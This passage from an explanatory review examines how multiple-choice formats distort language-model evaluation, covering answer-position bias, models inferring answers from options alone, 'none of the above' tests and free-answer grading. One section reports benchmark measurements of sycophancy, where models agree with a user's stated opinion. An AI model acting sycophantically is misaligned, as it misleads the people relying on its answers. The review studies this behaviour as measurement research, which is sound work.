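The models did much better with letters on questions about facts. On a set of hard school science questions, they averaged 77.8 percent with letters and 41.5 percent without. They did better without letters on tasks that ask for the most natural continuation of a text. On HellaSwag, one such test, they averaged 34.4 percent with letters and 70.8 percent without. Someone who tested these models only with letters would conclude that they can barely tell a sensible ending from an absurd one.

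Lee and colleagues then trained a small program to choose the better format for each question. Scores usually fell when the program learned from human-written rules, by an average of 16.96 points on one science test. They rose by 5.66 to 7.40 points over the better single format on the three continuation tasks when it learned from each model's own successes and failures.

These gains are doubtful because the program's input includes the position of the correct answer. If a model tends to choose A, the program can learn to select the lettered format whenever A is correct, so that the model's bias produces right answers. On WinoGrande, which has two options, the smallest Qwen3 model rose from about 53 to 81.2 percent, higher than the 71.3 percent reached by a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters. Leaked answer positions would explain this result better than hidden ability would. The leak does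 not affect the comparison of the two formats, which does not depend on the program.

### Format effects in safety tests

Developers also use multiple-choice questions to test whether models are biased or untruthful. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave five models 220 questions in a multiple-choice and an open version. The table shows the average percentage of safe or correct answers:

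| Test | Multiple choice | Open | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting the user's opinion | 33.7 | 53.3 | +19.6 |
| Social bias (BBQ) | 94.3 | 99.2 | +4.8 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 79.3 | 85.0 | +5.7 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.4 | 76.2 | -9.2 |

The first test measures sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. It used the same 70 questions in both formats, and the format changed which model looked safest. On multiple choice, GPT-5.2 led with 57.1 percent, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 with 42.1 percent. On open questions, Opus scored 75.0 percent and GPT-5.2 scored 60.0 percent.

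The differences between formats combine the effects of format and scoring, because a program extracted the chosen option from multiple-choice replies while another language model judged the open ones. The models therefore did not necessarily behave more safely in one format. Gringras makes the same point. An open question also omits the sycophantic option, which may make the test easier to pass.

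Another of Gringras's experiments avoids the difference in scoring. It concerns scaffolds, programs that organise a model's work on a task. One common type splits a question into parts, sends each part to the model separately and combines the results. Across four safety tests and six models, this scaffold lowered the share of safe answers from 75.9 to 68.6 percent. Gringras found that the separate parts almost never included the answer options.

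Gringras then restored the options and scored 200 questions on bias and misconceptions the same way in every condition. Opus gave 189 safe answers when asked directly, 157 through the scaffold and 186 with the options restored. Restoring the options recovered 40 to 91 percent of the loss in four of the five models, but none of it in Llama 4. The restored prompts also told the model to consider the options, which may account for some of the recovery. Even so, much of the apparent loss of safety in these four models came from missing answer choices, though anyone using the scaffold would still get the worse answers.

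### The size of the effect in larger models

For large models answering in English, the order of the options now usually moves accuracy by only a few points. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, ran about 14,000 MMLU questions four times, with the right answer always at A, then always at B, C or D. The table shows the difference in points between the best and the worst position:

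| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer after five examples | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

Larger models generally did better, but there were exceptions. Qwen3-32B, which is not in the table, did better than the much larger Qwen3-235B when answering directly. GPT-5.2 had its largest difference in English, 8.1 points, when its five examples included step-by-step reasoning. The five examples made the smallest model far more biased, perhaps because their correct answers were not spread evenly over the letters.

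The problem returns for some models in languages other than English. With step-by-step reasoning, the difference was 20.8 points for GPT-5.2 in Chinese and 29.5 points for Qwen3-32B in Arabic. For DeepSeek-V4, it was at most 3.4 points in all five languages. Li and colleagues used 1,425 questions for each language other than English, so chance could explain a difference of a point or two, but not the large differences for GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-32B.

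They also report that models with a long reasoning mode are almost immune to the bias. For multiple-choice questions, the evidence comes from only two DeepSeek models, one of which already had little bias to remove. Earlier work reviewed in *GYROval* found that asking for step-by-step reasoning does not eliminate the bias, which is consistent with the small differences remaining in the last column.

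Commercial models also rarely follow a misleading pattern in the examples. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) gave Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini three example medical questions whose correct answer was always B. On new questions where B was wrong, they chose it only 1 to 2 percent of the time. Liu's small base models mostly repeated a label after it appeared eight times in a row, but that test used more examples and did not list the answer options.

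The question format may still matter for recent models even where the order of the options does not. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (Vilar, Dantas Filho and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek 3.2 on exam questions about a method for managing software projects. All three did better when exactly one of several options was right than on true/false questions or questions with several right options. But each format had its own questions, so the true/false items may just have been harder.

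A small bias on MMLU can also hide a strong preference for certain answer positions that appears only when a model does not know the answer. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* removed the question from 400 legal items and left the options. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy then varied by 53 points depending on the position of the correct answer, while GPT-5.6's varied by 8.5 points. Reordering the options averages out this preference but does not remove clues to the answer in the options themselves.

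## How reasoning models draw on the options offered

The content of the options can also help a model find the answer. In the earlier question about net exports, a model can calculate the answer from the figures given. It can also try adding each option to the economy's spending to see which total matches its income, or rule out the two positive options because spending exceeds income. Both of these methods require a list of options, which people don't provide when they ask the question in their own words.

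In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) measured how much models gain from lists of answer options. They tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, or standard collections of test questions. Some were reasoning models, which always write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The others can reason when asked, but can also reply with a single letter.

### One question under five conditions

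| Condition | What the model receives | When it reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Options only | The options without the question | After seeing the options |
| Question only | The question without the options | Before writing its own answer |
| Both together | The question and the options | After seeing the options |
| Options delayed | The question, then the options | Before seeing the options, after which it gives only a letter |
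| None of the above | Any of the conditions with options, with "No other option is correct" in place of one of them | Depends on the condition |

To compare free answers with answers chosen from options, Raman and colleagues kept only questions that make sense without the options and have answers a program can check.

### The exploitation measure

Let k be the number of options, A_MC the share of questions a model gets right when it sees the question and the options together, and A_FT the share it gets right in free text, with the question only. The exploitation measure is

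E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT × (k − 1)/k.

The part in brackets is the model's accuracy above random guessing. The last term puts free-text accuracy on the same scale, because a model that knew every answer would beat guessing by (k − 1)/k. The formula can also be written as

E = A_MC − [A_FT + (1 − A_FT)/k],

where the square brackets contain the score of a model that solves what it can unaided and guesses the rest.

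With k = 4, A_MC = 0.80 and A_FT = 0.60, E is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10. Out of 100 questions, this model solves 60 without the options and would guess 10 of the other 40 correctly, for a total of 70. With the options it gets 80, which is 10 more than we would expect from guessing alone.

The exploitation measure, E, also counts partial knowledge, though its name suggests a trick. A model that can't produce any of the answers but knows enough to rule out two of the four options will score 50 percent by guessing between the other two, which gives it an E of 0.25.

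E also has a ceiling of (1 − A_FT)(k − 1)/k. OpenAI's o3 scored 77.34 percent without options, so its E on four-option questions could not exceed 0.17, however much the model relied on the options.

### Gains for reasoning models and others

Raman and colleagues report that models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher with options than without, and that the difference was even larger for reasoning models. This can't be true of o3, which had less than 23 points left to gain. Guessing explains part of the difference. With four options, it would raise a free-text score of 50 percent to 62.5 percent, but nearly every model gained more than that.

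Reasoning models generally had higher values of E. The three reasoning models with the highest values all had fewer than 14 billion parameters, partly because of a ceiling effect. Nearly all the reasoning models scored above 90 percent with options, and the larger ones scored higher without options, so the gap between their two scores was smaller.

Some models picked the option nearest to their own wrong result, as Song and colleagues had also seen. This accounted for about 23 percent of the cases in which reasoning models were right with options and wrong without them. For the 12-billion-parameter Gemma-3, which is not a reasoning model, it accounted for 86 percent of such cases.

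The grading may exaggerate the gap. A program compared the free-text answers with the correct number or formula, so an answer in a form it could not read would count as wrong even if a person would accept it.

Other tests show that reasoning models do not always gain the most from answer options. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested chatbots on one day's news questions with and without five options. The gap between the two formats was about 11 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, 15 percent for GPT-5 and 22 percent for the older and smaller GPT-4o-mini.

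Answer options can lower the scores of reasoning models. According to *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), reasoning models improved substantially on a test about what characters believe when the researchers removed the options. When the options were present, the models often stopped deducing the answer and looked for reasons to support one of the options. Without reasoning, however, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 55.7 to 51.0 percent when the options were removed.

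### Reasoning before and after the options appear

When models reasoned about the question before being given the options, then picked a letter without further reasoning, their multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to their free-text performance. Raman and colleagues could test ordinary models this way, but not most reasoning models, which reason again as soon as they are given the options. Qwen3 was an exception because its reasoning can be switched off for the second step.

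To isolate the gain from reading the question and the options together, they calculated

(A_MC − A_O) − (A_S − 1/k),

where A_O is accuracy with the options only. A_S is the share of questions the model got right either in free text or after the delayed options, so it gives the model two chances. The second chance helps because models often fail to match their own answer to an option. Qwen2.5-32B, for example, has a listed rate of 67.5 percent for choosing a wrong option after a correct free answer.

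The result was positive for all but one of the models compared, and higher for the Qwen3 models than for any ordinary model. The generous definition of A_S makes this gain harder to dismiss. The calculation assumes that the benefit of the options alone can be subtracted, but a model that also has the question may not use the clues in the options.

A study of video questions seems to suggest otherwise. In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026) tested three agents that search a video step by step, including one made by their own company. They compared each agent's scores when it saw the options from the start and when it saw them only after searching, when it was time to answer. Across all 18 combinations of agent and benchmark, withholding the options during the search never lowered the score by more than 3.4 points.

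The options helped these agents choose an answer but made little difference to how well they searched. This is compatible with Raman and colleagues' results, since they allowed only a letter after the options appeared. The video agents could still see their whole search record at the last step and reconsider it in light of the options. Delaying the options therefore keeps the search independent of them, but agents can still use them to make the final choice.

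### How a list gives its answer away

| Route to the answer | Example |
|---|---|
| Elimination | Discarding a food chain in which rabbits eat mice |
| Odd one out | Choosing "car engine" over a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle |
| Guessing the question | Inferring from the options that the question is about getting reliable results |
| Working backwards | Trying each value for net exports until the total is right |

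In *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024), Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger gave four open models only the answer options from three benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model beat a program that always picks the most common letter. LLaMA-2 beat it by 33 points on HellaSwag, where it scored 58.5 percent. People wrote HellaSwag's correct endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may have revealed the answer.

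They then tested several explanations. To check whether the models had memorised the answers, they showed them the question with four identical copies of the correct option, so that only a model that remembered the letter could do well. The models barely beat the baseline. They did worse on ARC (school science questions) and MMLU when they judged each option separately as true or false than when they saw the whole list, so comparing the options must have helped.

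The models could also guess the missing question. The researchers asked LLaMA-2 to write a question that fitted the options and then answer it. They examined 43 cases in which the model chose the correct option and its invented question had an answer among the options. In 42 percent of these cases, the invented question meant the same as the original.

*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025), a later study of newer models by two of the same researchers, found that GPT-5 scored 55.7 percent on ARC when shown only the answer options. The researchers read 180 chains of reasoning from three models and found that the models used superficial cues, but also recalled facts, eliminated options and guessed the missing question. When the models guessed a question and chose correctly on ARC, the guess matched the original 83 percent of the time,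 compared with 9 percent when they chose wrongly.

The "car engine" example came from a question about which object best demonstrates a reaction that gives off heat. In its written reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because it was the only item that does not belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly chose the glass bottle. Written reasoning is only partial evidence of how a model reached its answer, but changing the list confirmed the explanation in this case.

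Indirect evidence also suggests that models work backwards from the options. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) compared choosing an option with writing a program to calculate the answer. The official answers to 19 of the 67 question templates were defective. Removing these templates raised accuracy by 6 to 18 points for calculated answers but by only 2 to 6 points for chosen options. Evidently, the models had often picked the official answer from the list even when a proper calculation would not have produced it.

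It is less clear that reasoning itself makes models better at using such clues. In the tests by Raman and colleagues, even the weakest reasoning model beat the best ordinary model when both saw only the options, but the models also differed in other abilities. When Balepur and colleagues compared the same models with and without reasoning in 2025, reasoning improved accuracy on the options alone in only 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* reports a similar result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on legal questions. Step-by-step reasoning raised its accuracy from 73.8 to 80.5 percent when it saw the question. When it saw only the options, its accuracy rose from 34.3 to 38.8 percent, which could be due to chance.

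### Harder options and filtered questions

A natural remedy is to write better wrong answers. Raman and colleagues compared MMLU with the harder MMLU-Pro using the options-only score

(k × A_O − 1)/(k − 1),

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. Most models scored lower on MMLU-Pro, so the harder options did help somewhat. But ordinary models still beat guessing, two Mistral models scored higher than on MMLU, and reasoning models found more clues in MMLU-Pro than ordinary models found in MMLU.

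The options reveal more when a model is trained to look for clues in them. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen3 model to choose among options without seeing the question. It reached 39 percent on MMLU and 41 percent on MMLU-Pro, where guessing yields only 10. On the scale above, these scores are 0.19 and 0.34. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional wrong answers in MMLU-Pro, and they may share features that a trained model can detect. These figures show how much information the options contain, but not that a model uses it when it also sees the question.

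Much longer lists of options may test models better. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) reports that models with nearly perfect scores on short lists often did worse with 100 options. The main cause was the number of easily confused answers, not the length of the text.

Another remedy is to remove the questions that models can answer from the options alone. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* tested this on 11,990 questions from an examination for Ukrainian judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered each question from its options alone, in eight random orders, and the study dropped the questions it got right at least five times. On the remaining 8,128 questions, Haiku scored 20.4 percent from the options alone, which is below chance, while GPT-5.6 scored 51.5 percent.

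One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently, and two of the options are "perform minor everyday transactions" and "perform various everyday transactions". Only the first uses the wording of the law, so a model that knows the civil code can pick it out without seeing the question. Replacing the wrong options with correct answers to other questions lowered Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 38.6 to 16.8 percent. The revised test is no better, because anyone who knew that the wrong options were correct answers to other questions could use this to rule them out.

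The format of the options made a bigger difference. In a set of Swiss law questions, the options are phrases such as "i and iii", which refer to statements in the question and mean nothing without it. GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both scored 22.8 percent on this set when given the options without the question.

### "None of the above" as the correct answer

Replacing the correct option with "none of the above" should make it harder to pick an answer just because it looks right. Raman and colleagues did this in one of every k questions, where k is the number of options, and replaced a wrong option in the rest, so always choosing "none of the above" would score no better than guessing. When the models were shown only the options, reasoning models' lead over ordinary ones shrank from 12.63 to 5.29 points. The reasoning models chose "none of the above" 55.82 percent of the time, although it was correct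 in only about a quarter of cases. In their written reasoning, they often treated the list as a trick question.

When the question was present, DeepSeek R1 with 70 billion parameters chose the added option, "none of the above", in 58 percent of the cases where it was correct, and rarely chose it when another option was correct. Raman and colleagues take this as a sign that most reasoning models choose "none of the above" selectively, but in their results only 21 percent of QwQ-32B's "none of the above" answers were correct, about what random choices would give.

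In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct answer in 68 medical questions with "none of the other answers", and a clinician checked each question. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 92.65 to 83.82 percent, o3-mini's from 95.59 to 79.41, and that of Llama-3.3-70B, which is not a reasoning model, from 80.88 to 42.65. Bedi and colleagues attribute such losses to a reliance on familiar answer patterns. By that standard, the two reasoning models relied on these patterns least. But the new option was correct in all 68 questions, so a tendency to choose it would also have kept their scores high.

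A drop in accuracy on "none of the above" questions does not prove a lack of reasoning either. *WiCkeD* (2025) cites research in which people also avoided "none of the above" when it was correct, apparently because the option lowered their confidence. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) draws the same parallel between people and models, and reports that special training raised a model's accuracy on these questions to only 57.7 percent.

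### Scoring free answers against a reference

Removing the options avoids all these clues but makes grading harder, because a correct answer can take many forms. Chandak and colleagues recommend answer matching, in which the tested model answers in its own words and a second model decides whether that answer means the same as a reference answer. The second model does not have to solve the question.

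They measured agreement between two graders with Scott's π,

π = (P_o − P_e)/(1 − P_e),

where P_o is the share of answers on which the graders agree and P_e the share expected by chance. If two graders each accept half the answers and agree on 90 percent, π is 0.8.

On difficult mathematics problems, they compared several methods with a program that checks the final answer:

| Grading method | Agreement (π) |
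|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Judging each option separately | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek V3 without a reference answer | 0.72 |
| Small Qwen3 model with a reference answer | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 with a reference answer | 0.98 |

When multiple choice and the program disagreed, 85 percent of the time the model had chosen the correct option but failed to produce the answer on its own. The comparison somewhat favours answer matching, because the matching models graded the same responses that the program graded, while multiple choice required a new attempt, which can differ from the first even without a change of format.

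People graded the free answers for MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Recent models' grades agreed with theirs about as well as the human graders agreed with each other. Switching to free answers also changed the rankings. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up, while a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek R1's output fell considerably on MMLU-Pro. On GPQA-Diamond, scores dropped by more than 20 points, and the best model reached 60 percent.

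These results apply only to questions with one clear answer. More than half of the original questions did not qualify, often because they needed the options to show what kind of answer was wanted. The rest came disproportionately from science and mathematics. Chandak and colleagues also did not test whether a model could fool the grader with vague or multiple answers.

Incomplete reference answers are another source of error. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, had people check answers to trivia questions by looking up the facts. Models that graded with only the reference answers rejected about 16 to 20 percent of the correct answers and accepted about 3 to 7 percent of the wrong ones. The human graders in the study by Chandak and colleagues compared answers with the reference, so their agreement with the models could not reveal gaps in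 the reference.

A grader may also disregard the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told the grader to go by the reference. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5 to 49.8 percent, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6 to 95.3 percent.

The study by Piercy and colleagues shows how much the choice of grader matters. The table gives the scores of Gemini 3.6 Flash on three video benchmarks in percent. Two models graded the free answers, and in the last column another model matched each free answer to the nearest option:

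| Benchmark | Options, no video | Options and video | Free answer, Claude Sonnet 4.5 as grader | Free answer, GPT-5.4 mini as grader | Free answer matched to an option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 40.3 | 86.7 | 63.2 | 54.0 | 77.1 |
| EgoSchema | 47.6 | 80.6 | 22.6 | 30.2 | 73.9 |
| LVBench | 40.4 | 84.1 | 63.8 | 56.0 | 67.7 |

On EgoSchema, both graders rejected nearly all the free answers, even though most were closer to the correct option than to any other. Some may have been too vague to deserve credit, but a large part of the apparent gap between multiple choice and free answers comes from how strictly the answers were graded. Across the study, a stricter standard widened the average gap from 13 to 42 points.

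Across all six benchmarks, the model kept about half of its multiple-choice accuracy without the video. Part of that accuracy comes from guessing, and the model kept 29 percent of its accuracy above chance.

### Using the options and understanding the question

Balepur and colleagues argued in 2025 that choosing the right answer without seeing the question is not always a flaw. Ruling out a false statement takes knowledge of the subject, and working out the missing question from its possible answers requires difficult inference. Students with partial knowledge use the same methods. Checking a result against a list is also sensible when the list is part of the real task, as when a doctor asks which of four named drugs is safe for a patient.

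The reasoning models in these experiments use the options in this way but still mostly respond to the question. T0++, by contrast, often judged whether one sentence followed from another even when the instruction was for a different task. On 400 of the filtered Ukrainian questions, GPT-5.6 scored 52 percent with the options only and 96 percent when the question was included. On the Swiss questions, where the options alone did not reveal the answer, its score rose from 22.8 to 80.8 percent. A model can therefore understand a question and still get part of its score from the options.

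How much this matters depends on what the score is used to predict. Raman and colleagues cite a study of real ChatGPT conversations in which only 7.2 percent of requests resembled multiple-choice questions. In the rest, the user offers no list of answers, so the free-text score is the better predictor.
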